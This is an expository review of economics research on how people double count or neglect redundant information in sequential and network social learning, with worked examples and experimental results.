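The same ball can influence several of the guesses a person sees, because everyone who guessed after it was drawn may already have taken it into account. When people see each other's balls instead, each ball appears only once.

Suppose people take turns stating a probability, each after drawing a ball with a precision of 0.7. The first draws a white ball and says 70%. The second hears this, also draws a white ball, and says 84.5%. That figure already reflects both balls, so the third person should start from it and ignore the 70%. If the third ball is black, the correct answer is 70%. Someone who treats the two statements as independent evidence starts from 92.7%, as if three white balls had been drawn, and says 84.5% after drawing a black ball.

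### Naive inference

Eyster and Rabin (2010) modelled double counting in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*. People in the model know that others respond to their own signals, but overlook that others also learn from earlier guesses. They therefore treat each earlier guess as if it reflected only that person's private signal. Eyster and Rabin call this naive inference and attribute it to inattention rather than to a belief that other people are too unsophisticated to learn.

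Double counting is easiest to see in a task where each person privately receives a number, sees all earlier entries, and enters the total of the numbers received so far.

| Person | Own number | Correct entry | Entry under naive inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 17 |

The third person should add 1 to the latest entry, but instead adds up 3, 5 and 1. The fourth adds up 3, 5 and 9, which counts the first number four times and the second twice. In general, person t counts the signal of an earlier person i

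2^(t − 1 − i)

times, so the tenth person counts the first signal 256 times. The same weights apply to balls, because log odds add up just as these numbers do.

Under naive inference, a few misleading signals at the start can therefore outweigh everything that comes later. If the two states are equally likely at first, a Bayesian has at most a 1 in 99 chance of becoming at least 99% sure of the wrong one. Eyster and Rabin simulated sequences with signals that ranged from useless to almost conclusive. The tenth person gave the true state a probability of 5% or less in 11% of sequences under naive inference, compared with 0.2% when everyone was Bayesian.

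Eyster and Rabin also show that naive beliefs almost always end up close to certainty, whether right or wrong. Sánchez Peña (2026) found a gap in the proof and closed it without changing the result. Oddly, this means that if a long line of naive people all stay around 90% sure of X, the state is probably Y, since only a steady supply of signals for Y could have stopped their confidence from growing.

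Naive inference does no harm if each person sees only the latest statement, because there is then nothing to count twice. It is hard to detect from choices between two boxes. In a standard cascade game where each ball indicates the right box with probability 2/3, someone who sees five guesses of X and draws a ball favouring X should be 89% sure of X. A naive person would be 98% sure, but both would guess X.

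### Milder forms of the error

Few people are likely to count a signal 256 times, so *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful* (Eyster and Rabin, 2013) defines redundancy neglect more broadly. Suppose a person's most recent predecessors, say the last ten, all raise their log odds by the same amount. Someone who neglects redundancy responds by raising their own log odds by more than that amount. If they raise them by twice as much, they are treating ten people as two independent pieces of evidence. Even this mild neglect gives a group some chance of becoming certain of the wrong state, provided everyone makes the error and nobody subtracts earlier statements to correct for it.

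Eyster and Rabin illustrate the problem with doctors who see which medicines their predecessors prescribed, but not whether the patients recovered. In one example, a good medicine cures 20% of patients and a bad one 10%. A doctor should give up on a medicine after six failures in a row, even if 32 earlier doctors kept prescribing it, because all but the first may have been imitating. They have mercury in mind, which was the leading treatment for syphilis for about four centuries, though they admit that its effectiveness is still hard to judge.

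### Adding up coin flips

Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, ran an experiment with 168 students at University College London. For each entry, a computer simulated 100 coin flips, and the participant's signal was the number of heads minus tails. Participants saw all earlier entries and tried to enter the total of all earlier signals plus their own. A perfect answer was worth £24, and each unit of error reduced the payment by 25p. The task did not require Bayes' rule, so a wrong updating weight could not cause mistakes. Researchers can also usually tell from the entries exactly which rule a participant followed, which they could not do from probabilities rounded to the nearest ten.

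Half the students played in single file, taking turns in sequences of 24 entries. The correct rule is to add one's own signal to the latest entry. From the fourth turn onwards, 75% of entries followed this rule exactly. Participants added up all earlier entries, as naive inference predicts, in only 4% of cases, and used only their own signals in 7%. Most of the other entries fit no simple rule.

Among entries that missed the true total, 72% missed it in the direction that naive inference predicts. A participant who correctly adds a signal to an inflated entry carries the error forward, so a miss in this direction isn't necessarily that participant's double counting. From the fourth turn onwards, only 17% of entries were exactly right, although 75% followed the correct rule. In one game, several participants added up everything they saw and drove the entries above 1,800 before others brought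 them back towards zero.

The damage was small on average. Participants earned £18.25, compared with the £16.99 they would have earned by entering only their own signals. But errors accumulate, so the damage would be greater in longer sequences. Eyster and colleagues simulated sequences of 48 turns in which 81% of people followed the correct rule, 11% added up everything and 8% used only their own signals. The last person earned £8.26 on average, while someone who ignored everybody else would have earned £11.87.

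The 75% may overstate how well participants understood the problem, because adding a signal to the latest number is natural even for someone who has never thought about why the older entries don't matter. The rule is correct only if everyone else follows it, so participants with rational expectations would have allowed for other people's double counting and given the latest entry less than full weight. The median participant gave it full weight, when the best weight was typically about 0.79. People seem to have expected too few mistakes from others here, perhaps because adding two numbers looks too easy to get wrong. In the experiment by Çelen and colleagues, the students who bid for guesses expected too many.

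### Four people at a time

The other 84 students played in six periods, with four people entering at once. They saw all entries from earlier periods, but not those of the three people entering with them. In this version, copying the latest entries was no longer enough.

Write S₁ and S₂ for the sums of the four signals in the first two periods, and A₁ and A₂ for the sums of the four entries. First-period participants have only their own signals, so A₁ = S₁. Each second-period participant should add A₁ to their own signal. Four people do this, so

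A₂ = S₂ + 4A₁.

A third-period participant needs S₁ + S₂, which is

A₁ + (A₂ − 4A₁) = A₂ − 3A₁.

The participant should therefore add up the second-period entries, subtract three times each first-period entry, and add their own signal. The first-period signals appear four times in A₂, so the subtraction removes the three extra copies.

In one game, the first-period signals were −8, −10, −6 and 6, which sum to −18. The second-period signals were −2, −6, 16 and 0, so the correct second-period entries were −20, −24, −2 and −18, which sum to −64. The rule gives −64 + 54 = −10, the true sum of the eight signals. Adding all eight entries would give −82.

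By the same logic, apparent agreement can be evidence for the opposite conclusion. Suppose four people each say that X is 60% likely, and four more, who have heard them, also say 60%. The first four statements alone justify 84%, so each member of the second group must have had fairly strong evidence for Y to say only 60%. Taken together, the eight statements imply that X is about 4% likely, whereas naive inference gives 96%. Eyster and Rabin show that most arrangements other than single file require some subtraction of this kind.

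The table shows how many of the 84 entries in each period followed the correct rule and how many followed the rule of adding up everything. A few entries fit more than one rule.

| Period | Correct rule | All earlier entries added up | No simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 18 | 37 |
| 4 | 16 | 22 | 44 |
| 5 | 6 | 29 | 49 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 73 |

Participants made the right subtraction in about 35% of entries in the third period, where it is simplest, and in 16% of entries over the last four periods combined. Eyster and colleagues knew of no earlier evidence that people ever do this. But too few participants did so to stop double counting from distorting later entries. The next table shows how much each first-period signal influenced later entries.

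| Period | Correct weight | Estimated weight | Weight under naive inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.1 | 25 |
| 5 | 1 | 13.5 | 125 |
| 6 | 1 | 19.6 | 625 |

By the last period, participants were in effect counting the first signals about 20 times. This error was large, but far smaller than naive inference predicts. The true total was usually between 10 and 70 in absolute value, but the average entry was more than 600.

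Seeing other people's entries made participants worse off. They earned £14.93 on average, when they could have earned £18.32 by entering their own signals and ignoring everyone else. In the last three periods, they earned £8.90 when they could have earned £16.60 this way. They would have done best to discard 98% of what they inferred from other people's entries.

Following the correct rule did not prevent large errors. In the last period of the game described above, the earlier signals added up to −12, and the four entries were −34, −1,654, −2,046 and −1,732. The worst entry, −2,046, came from a participant who applied the rule perfectly. By the sixth period, the rule puts weights of 1, −3, 9, −27 and 81 on successively earlier periods, so it magnifies other people's mistakes.

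Some participants may have noticed the overlap without being able to work out the −3. Consistent with this, many entries fit no simple rule, and some participants pulled extreme totals back towards zero. Participants also seem to have trusted each other less than in single file. A model in which people allow for others' mistakes fits these entries better than one in which they don't, whereas in single file it fits worse. The experiment therefore shows that people fail to remove redundant information, though not necessarily because they overlook it.

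### Stated beliefs in sequence

De Filippis and colleagues analysed the second person's answers from sequences of up to ten people, and Angrisani and colleagues used the full sequences to look for double counting. Before drawing a ball, each person saw the earlier participants' final answers and stated a first belief.

The theories they compare differ in how much weight each earlier ball has in a participant's first belief. The table shows these weights for the fourth person in a sequence, and the belief that results if the first three balls were white.

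| Theory | First ball | Second ball | Third ball | First belief in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 93% |
| Naive inference | 4 | 2 | 1 | 99.7% |
| Coarse inference | 3 | 2 | 1 | 99.4% |
| Overconfidence | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 78% |

In Guarino and Jehiel's theory of coarse inference, people know how often each statement occurs in each state but ignore how earlier statements influenced later ones. The theory also predicts that people overweight early balls, but less severely.

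In the overconfidence theory, people think others may misread their balls, so they give each earlier ball a weight of k, which is less than 1, and their own ball a weight of 1. Everyone knows that everyone else does this, so they can work out the colour of each ball from whether the stated probability went up or down. Suppose the first two people state log odds of a₁ and a₂. The first ball is worth a₁ and the second a₂ − ka₁, because the second person has already included a discounted version of the first ball. The third person's first belief is therefore

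k × a₁ + k × (a₂ − ka₁) = k × a₂ + k(1 − k) × a₁.

With k = 0.49, the latest statement gets a weight of 0.49 and the one before it gets 0.25. Although earlier statements get less weight than later ones, all earlier balls get equal weight.

The estimate for all positions together is 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.71). Early balls did not count for more than later ones, and Angrisani and colleagues could not reject equal weights at any position in the sequence. They clearly rejected both naive and coarse inference. Participants gave their own ball a weight of about 1, except in the tenth position, where the weight was higher. Overconfidence therefore fits best of the four.

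The name is a little misleading, because participants neglected their neighbours' information rather than overweighting their own balls. A weight of 0.49 would be correct if neighbours misread their balls about 24% of the time, but participants moved their beliefs in the wrong direction after only 6% of balls, an error rate that would justify a weight of about 0.87.

Thirty other participants saw up to four balls themselves, with no neighbours. They gave every ball about the same weight, close to 1, although the weights were somewhat higher after four balls because some participants answered 0% or 100%. Therefore, neither a general updating error nor a habit of favouring the latest evidence explains the discount in the main experiment.

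These results conflict less with the coin-flip experiment than they seem to. In that experiment too, early signals had no clearly excessive influence when people acted in single file. The results differ mainly on neglect, since participants in the coin-flip experiment took the latest entry at full value. Angrisani and colleagues suggest that people trust their predecessors more when the task is easy. Their method also describes the median participant, so it could miss a minority who double count. In the coin-flip experiment, such a minority had little effect on the median entry but sometimes a very large effect on the average.

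### Neglect and double counting together

Underweighting other people's guesses and double counting them can cancel out, and the definition of redundancy neglect allows for both at once. Someone who gives each of ten guesses half the weight an independent guess deserves still reacts as strongly as they should to five independent guesses.

Suppose everyone in a sequence weights each earlier statement at 0.59 of its face value in log odds and treats all of them as independent. For the fourth person, the first ball has a weight of about 1.5, the second 0.9 and the third 0.6. The average is 1, so a study that estimates a single weight on "other people's information" would find no error.

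If all three balls are white, the fourth person's first belief is 93%, which is correct. The errors appear when the balls differ in colour. After a white ball and two black ones, the correct probability of X is 30%, but this person says 49%, because they give the first ball almost as much weight as the other two combined.

Eyster and Rabin argue that experiments have wrongly concentrated on how people weigh their own signal against everyone else's. How people weigh early signals against late ones matters more for whether a group eventually finds the truth. Underweighting everyone else's signals slows learning, but later signals can still correct early mistakes. If early signals keep gaining weight, those mistakes may never be corrected.

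Some evidence suggests that people make both errors. According to Angrisani and colleagues, participants in Kübler and Weizsäcker's cascade game seemed to count how many people had chosen each option, giving each choice too little weight and ignoring the order. But in an experiment by Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, participants did much better when they saw at least part of the sequence of choices than when they saw only a total, so they must have made some use of the order.

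Long sequences are best for detecting a mixture of neglect and double counting, because the imbalance between the weights on early and late balls grows with every step. If everyone took each statement at 0.3 of its face value, the tenth person would give the first ball a weight of 2.4 and the ninth ball only 0.3. Angrisani and colleagues found no imbalance like this, so their typical participant probably did not combine neglect with much double counting.

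### Overlapping reports without neighbours

People may double count because they don't think about what their neighbours have seen, or because they handle overlapping evidence badly wherever it comes from. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) studied the second possibility in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. As Eyster and colleagues describe the findings, people neglect the correlation between signals that share a source, and so count that source twice.

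A task can isolate this error by mixing one source's estimate into the others. Suppose four equally reliable sources estimate a quantity at 100, 20, 20 and 20, so the best estimate is their average, 40. A participant sees the first number directly, but a computer averages each of the others with the first before showing them. The participant therefore sees 100, 60, 60 and 60. A participant who knows how the computer works can recover the original numbers, since 2 × 60 − 100 = 20. One who averages the four reports instead will answer 70, which gives the first source a weight of 62.5% rather than 25%.

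The natural control is to show a second group the original four numbers. If they answer 40 and the first group answers 70, neither poor averaging nor distrust of other people can explain the difference. The individual answers matter too, since an average of 55 in the first group could mean that everyone corrected for half of the overlap, or that half the participants corrected for all of it and the rest corrected for none.

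An error in a task like this is an error in updating. The same difficulty could account for some of the double counting in the coin-flip experiment, where the overlaps were much harder to untangle. It would also help explain why participants did so much worse when people guessed four at a time than when they guessed one at a time. Eyster and colleagues cite experiments on a different problem, allowing for how evidence was selected, in which people also did worse as the task became more demanding.

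Computer neighbours like Foroughifar's would also help to separate the two explanations here. If the computers always followed the correct rule, participants who still added up everything in the third period would be failing to account for the overlap itself.

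## Double counting in networks and repeated exchange

In the sequences described so far, each person guessed once and never heard from the people who came later. When people keep exchanging guesses, a person's own earlier guess can come back through a neighbour and look like new evidence.

Suppose Anna draws a white ball, a signal with a precision of 0.7, and Ben draws no ball. In each round, both state the probability of X after seeing the other's answer from the previous round.

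| Round | Anna, correct | Ben, correct | Anna, double counting | Ben, double counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 84.5% | 84.5% |

In round 2, Ben adopts Anna's 70%. In round 3, Anna hears 70% from Ben, which is only her own first answer repeated, so she should ignore it. If she takes it as independent evidence, she will answer as if she had seen two white balls. Ben makes the same mistake if he counts Anna's 70% again because she repeated it. If both keep doing this, they will be 96.7% sure of X in round 4, even though they have seen only one ball between them.

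If Ben draws a new ball in every round, his answers after the first round still contain new information, so Anna can't ignore them. She has to subtract the part of each answer that came from her, much as participants in the coin-flip experiment had to subtract earlier entries.

### Averaging neighbours' guesses

A Bayesian avoids double counting by tracking what each neighbour could have learned, and from whom. DeGroot learning is a much simpler rule. In each round, people replace their belief with the average of their own and their neighbours' latest answers, without considering where those answers came from.

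When people average, double counting changes whose evidence counts most but doesn't make them overconfident. Anna and Ben would both say 60% in round 2 and stay there. Suppose instead that one person sees six others, who see only that person. If everyone keeps averaging their own answer equally with the answers they see, the group gradually settles on a belief in which the central person's first answer has 37% of the weight and each of the others has less than 11%. All seven balls were equally informative, but the central person's answer keeps coming back through six neighbours.

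If people can only name a box, the equivalent rule is to follow the majority among their own and their neighbours' last guesses, and to keep their own guess if there is a tie. Part of a network can then get stuck on the wrong box. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, call a group a clan if every member has at least as many links inside the group as outside it. Once all the members of a clan agree, each member's own guess and those of their neighbours in the clan outvote any outsiders, so no member who follows the rule changes their guess again. Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated this rule on the real social networks of 75 Indian villages, with signals of precision 0.6. On average, 20% to 25% of people got stuck on the wrong guess.

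### A network in which the two rules disagree

*A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) gives an example in which seven people each draw a ball whose colour indicates the true state with probability 0.7, then guess the state repeatedly. Four balls are white and three are black, so anyone who knew all seven would be 70% sure of X, the state that white indicates.

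| Person | Ball | Sees | Averaging, all rounds | Bayesian, rounds 1 and 2 | Bayesian, round 3 | Bayesian, round 4 | Bayesian, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 4 | X | X | X | X | X |
| 2 | White | 4 | X | X | X | X | X |
| 3 | White | 4, 5 | X | X | Y | X | X |
| 4 | White | 1, 2, 3, 5 | X | X | X | X | X |
| 5 | Black | 3, 4, 6, 7 | Y | Y | Y | X | X |
| 6 | Black | 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y | X |
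| 7 | Black | 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y | X |

After the first round, person 5 knows of three black balls and two white ones, and guesses Y again. Person 4 can work out from this second guess that persons 6 and 7 both drew black balls, and now knows all seven draws. Person 5 learns from person 4's second guess only that at least one of persons 1 and 2 drew a white ball, which still leaves Y slightly more likely, at 57%.

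In round 3, person 4 guesses X again. A Bayesian learns a lot from this guess, because person 4 now knows every ball. If everyone is Bayesian, person 5 switches to X in round 4, and persons 6 and 7 follow in round 5. Someone who averages treats person 4's third guess as the same vote for X as before. Persons 5, 6 and 7 form a clan, so if they average, they go on guessing Y forever.

### Indian villagers and Mexican students

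Chandrasekhar and colleagues ran an experiment on networks of this kind with 665 people from 19 villages in Karnataka, India, and repeated it with 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City. Groups of seven played on three networks. Each participant saw a drawing of the whole network and one ball that indicated the correct answer with probability 5/7, and guessed for an average of about six rounds. Participants kept a record of their neighbours' earlier guesses, so forgetting can't explain the results.

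The table shows how often participants behaved in ways that the Bayesian model rules out.

| Behaviour | India | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| A clan stays on the wrong guess when Bayesians would have changed | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| A participant fails to copy a neighbour who sees everything the participant sees, and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| A participant reacts to later guesses by a neighbour who can't know anything new | 93.1% | 61.4% |
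| A participant has enough information to know which colour most people drew, but still switches as averaging predicts | 94.5% | 60.0% |

The first row doesn't distinguish averaging from neglect, because people who ignored all their neighbours would also stay on the wrong guess. The last two rows are better evidence for averaging, because the participants in them responded to their neighbours when a Bayesian would not.

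Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated a model in which some people are Bayesian, the rest use averaging, and the Bayesians know how common each type is. The estimated share of Bayesians is 10% in India (standard error 13 percentage points) and 50% in Mexico (18 points). The Mexican share could therefore be anywhere from about 14% to 86%, and the difference between the two samples is not quite significant in a simple comparison. A second method, which looks at each person's choices separately, gives 10% for India and 40% for Mexico.

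The comment by Agranov, Gillen and Persitz corrects the theory behind the second row. Chandrasekhar and colleagues had argued that, if everyone is Bayesian, people should always copy a neighbour who sees everything they see and more. But person 3 in the example has two such neighbours, persons 4 and 5, and copying either one leads to a mistake in some round. Copying is safe only if the neighbour is also better informed than every other neighbour. The correction affects one position in one of the three networks, and Agranov and colleagues confirm that it changes none of the estimates.

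A more serious limitation is that the Bayesians in the model never expect others to make mistakes. In both samples, participants went against the majority they could see in about 13% of second-round guesses. If such mistakes are independent, a group of seven makes none in that round only about 38% of the time. A participant with rational expectations would be much less confident in the long chains of inference that the model requires. They might also sensibly respond to a neighbour who "can't know anything new", because a changed guess may correct a mistake from the first round. Some participants whom the model classifies as averaging may instead be allowing for other people's errors.

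Chandrasekhar and colleagues did not model Bayesians who allow for mistakes because the calculations would have taken too long. They estimate that if a computer could work out what Bayesians would do in one second when nobody makes mistakes, it would take about 377 million years when everyone allows for them.

### Larger networks

A mixture of Bayesians and people who average may also be the wrong description. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, studied networks of 18 people, each of whom got one ball, a signal with precision 0.7. Both models predict that in the second round people will follow the majority of the first guesses they can see, including their own. But participants in the minority tended to keep their own guess, especially when the majority was small. Neither model allows for this neglect of others'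 guesses, and a mixture of the two types didn't fit the data either.

From the third round on, people should often copy a neighbour who is better informed than everyone else they can see. Participants did this too rarely. They copied more often if that neighbour had changed their guess in the second round, which showed that the neighbour was listening to others.

To test whether distrust was responsible, Agranov and colleagues changed the rules in a network where one person sees everybody else. This central person no longer received a ball, so they had no private evidence to stick to, and everyone knew this. The change eliminated more than 70% of the errors that central people had made after starting in the minority, and others copied the central person more often. This suggests that people had held back partly because they expected the central person to be stubborn. Central people had in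 fact been somewhat stubborn, which justified some of the distrust, but Agranov and colleagues calculate that participants copied far less than the actual stubbornness warranted.

### What people know about the network

People who average use only their neighbours' guesses, so knowing the rest of the network should not change what they guess. *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks* (Grimm and Mengel, 2020) tested this with groups of seven and signals of precision 4/7. Some participants knew only who their own neighbours were, some also knew how many links people had, and some saw the whole network.

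This information affected how many people guessed correctly, which is evidence against simple averaging. Averaging still matched more individual decisions than the Bayesian model did. Both models correctly predicted what a group would eventually agree on in only 25% to 30% of cases.

Grimm and Mengel conclude that people discount neighbours whose information overlaps, but more crudely than a Bayesian would. In the rule they propose, people start from an average and shift weight to their own signal when more of their neighbours are connected to each other, taking the same amount from each neighbour. Suppose a participant has three neighbours, two of whom can see each other. A Bayesian would look for overlap in what those two say after the first round. The proposed rule also discounts the third neighbour, who has no link to either.

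People seem to realise that a close-knit group provides less independent evidence than its size suggests, but they don't seem to work out whose evidence they have already counted. This behaviour falls between tracking sources and ignoring them. A study that tested only those two extremes would classify many of them as averaging, because their choices are usually closer to an average than to the Bayesian answer.

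### When two people watch each other

Neglect and double counting are easier to tell apart with only two people. In *Individual vs. Social Learning*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2020) gave each subject a series of private signals and asked for a guess after each one. In the one-way version, the subject also saw the earlier guesses of a partner who saw only their own signals. In the two-way version, the partners saw each other's earlier guesses.

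In the one-way version, the subject cannot influence the partner, so the partner's guess never reflects the subject's own earlier guesses, and reacting too little to it is neglect. In the two-way version, the correct reaction depends on what the subject guessed before. Suppose the partner sees two balls of precision 0.7 and treats any guess by the subject as one more ball. The partner tosses a coin if the evidence is even, and ends up guessing X. The table shows how much this guess is worth to the subject.

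| What the partner saw of the subject | Value of the partner's guess of X |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 ball |
| A guess of X | 0.68 of a ball |
| A guess of Y | 2 balls |

A partner who has seen the subject guess X will agree unless both of the partner's own balls are black, so agreement reveals little. If the subject guessed Y, the partner will guess X only after drawing two white balls. Subjects who neglect the partner react too weakly in every row. Subjects who overlook their own influence on the partner's guess react equally to agreement and disagreement with their last guess, and so give agreement too much weight relative to disagreement. An experimenter can therefore measure neglect from the overall size of the reaction, and double counting from whether the reaction changes with the subject's own past guesses.

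Evdokimov and Garfagnini found both errors. The median subject extracted about 20% of the available information from the partner's guesses in the one-way version and 1.6% in the two-way version. Subjects in the two-way version also treated the partner's guesses as if their own earlier guesses had not influenced the partner. Seeing a partner's guesses did not make subjects more accurate in either version.

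The double counting probably did little harm here, because subjects gave their partner's guesses so little weight. But it makes the fall from 20% to 1.6% harder to explain. Worry about hearing their own opinions repeated would have given subjects a reason to pay less attention in the two-way version, but they apparently didn't notice the problem. The medians also don't show how many people used their partner's guesses well.

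### Three experiments that seem to conflict

Results from larger groups are mixed. In *Treasure Hunt*, Mobius, Phan and Szeidl (2015) found almost no double counting when students talked freely to each other. In *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2017) found that people learned less from each other when they could see more guesses, as naive inference predicts. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) found that people chose better when they saw guesses that added no new information. The three settings differ in what people could find out about each other.

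| Experiment | What people learn from each other | How the same evidence can arrive twice |
|---|---|---|
| Mobius and colleagues | Anything they choose to say, including who told them | Several acquaintances pass on one person's suggestion |
| Dasaratha and He | The guesses of some of the people before them | Those people saw many of the same earlier guesses |
| *Learning Through Imitation* | Everyone's balls and everyone's guesses | Each guess is based on balls that everyone has already seen |

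### Conversations and lost messages

In the treasure hunt, 789 students at an American university had four days to answer three questions about an imaginary treasure, such as whether Julius Caesar or Napoleon had found it. Each student received a suggested answer to each question. The suggestions were right 55% of the time, and the students knew that most people's were correct, so it made sense to ask others. Everyone who got all three answers right won two cinema tickets, so nobody lost by helping others. The students also reported whom they had talked to.

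The students' final answers were right 61.3% of the time. When choosing an answer, they gave a conversation partner's suggestion about 40% as much weight as their own, and the suggestion of someone two conversations away about 10% as much.

If people double count, a suggestion should have more influence when it can reach them by more routes. Mobius and colleagues found no such effect for suggestions from people a student had talked to directly, but did find one for suggestions from people two conversations away. Double counting could explain the second result, but so could lost messages. Suppose each intermediary independently passes on a suggestion 25% of the time. With two intermediaries, the suggestion reaches the student 44% of the time, so it will have more influence on average even if the student never counts anything twice. After a direct conversation, the student has already heard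 the suggestion, so extra routes should matter only if the student double counts.

Mobius and colleagues estimated a model in which messages can be lost and a parameter measures double counting, from 0 (people always know the source of a report and count it once) to 1 (people count every report as new). The estimate was close to 0, and they could reject 1. They think students attached names to the information they passed on, so someone who heard "Caesar" twice could tell that both reports came from the same person.

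This rules out the idea that people double count whenever evidence reaches them by several routes. But double counting was easy to avoid here, because suggestions rarely travelled more than two steps, leaving few reports to keep track of, and students could ask where an answer came from. In most laboratory experiments, people see only guesses, and every guess reaches its recipients. Mobius and colleagues suspect that double counting is worst on the topics people discuss most, because people lose track of sources as reports accumulate. The experiment also doesn't show that students used each other's information fully. The 40% weight could mean that students neglected what others told them, or that some suggestions were never mentioned in conversation.

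### Sparse and dense networks

Dasaratha and He removed the option of asking about sources. They placed people in sequences of 40 and gave each a private signal. Each person had a 25% chance of seeing any given predecessor's guess in sparse networks and a 75% chance in dense ones. Participants knew these figures but couldn't see who had observed whom.

Under naive inference, an early signal gains weight with every route by which it can reach a later person. If people state exact beliefs and see each predecessor with probability q, person t on average counts the signal of an earlier person i

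q(1 + q)^(t − 1 − i)

times. The tenth person would count the first signal about 1.5 times in a sparse network and 66 times in a dense one. The guesses in the experiment were only two-way, so these figures exaggerate the difference, but they show why extra links can do harm.

In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019), Dasaratha and He measured success by the accuracy of the last eight people in each sequence, a measure they registered before collecting data. Seeing others' guesses raised these people's accuracy by 8.73 percentage points in sparse networks and by 4.12 points in dense ones. The difference has a p-value of 0.024, based on 130 networks of each kind.

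Dasaratha and He say that rational people would not have done twice as well with fewer links. Neglect alone doesn't explain this well either, because people who ignored everyone else's guesses were about equally common in both kinds of network. Early participants did better in dense networks, which also fits naive inference, since the first few guesses have had little chance to influence each other. Averaged over all 40 people, density made no significant difference. But the experiment measures group accuracy, so it can't show how many people double counted or by how much.

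### Guesses that add no information

In *Learning Through Imitation*, groups of eight guessed for 20 rounds which of two urns the computer had picked. After each guess, everyone received a new ball with a precision of 0.6. In one version, participants saw all the balls the group had received so far. In another, they also saw everyone's past guesses. A Bayesian would count the balls and ignore the guesses, so both versions should give the same results. Anyone who treats the guesses as extra evidence is double counting the balls.

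Participants who saw the guesses were nevertheless right about 5% more often. The benefit was greatest when the numbers of red and green balls were close. In those rounds, 79% chose the colour that had come up more often, compared with 73% of those who saw only the balls. When one colour far outnumbered the other, participants barely reacted to the guesses.

This is probably because people count badly. If each of seven people picks the leading colour 73% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 91% of the time. Other people's guesses are therefore useful to someone who has trouble counting, even though all the evidence behind them is already on the screen. Among both high and low scorers on a short IQ test, participants who relied more on the guesses when the count was close were more accurate.

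This result rules out the view that reacting to redundant guesses always makes people worse off, but it doesn't show that people avoid double counting. They may well have given the guesses too much weight, but because all the balls were in view, new evidence could always correct a mistaken majority. In Dasaratha and He's experiment, later participants could not check what the early guesses were based on. The comparison is also limited because only three sessions, with 82 people, used the version without guesses. All three were online, while half the sessions with guesses were in a laboratory, though results with guesses were similar in both settings.

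Two further versions hid other people's balls, as in Evdokimov and Garfagnini's experiment. In these versions too, participants were more accurate when they saw the group's guesses than when they saw only their own balls, by about 5 points in the first half of the game and 10 in the second. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues think Evdokimov and Garfagnini found no benefit from seeing guesses because their subjects had only one partner. A single guess is less reliable than the majority of several. But when balls were private, groups of four did as well as groups of eight, so if group size explains the different results, most of the benefit must come from the first two or three neighbours.
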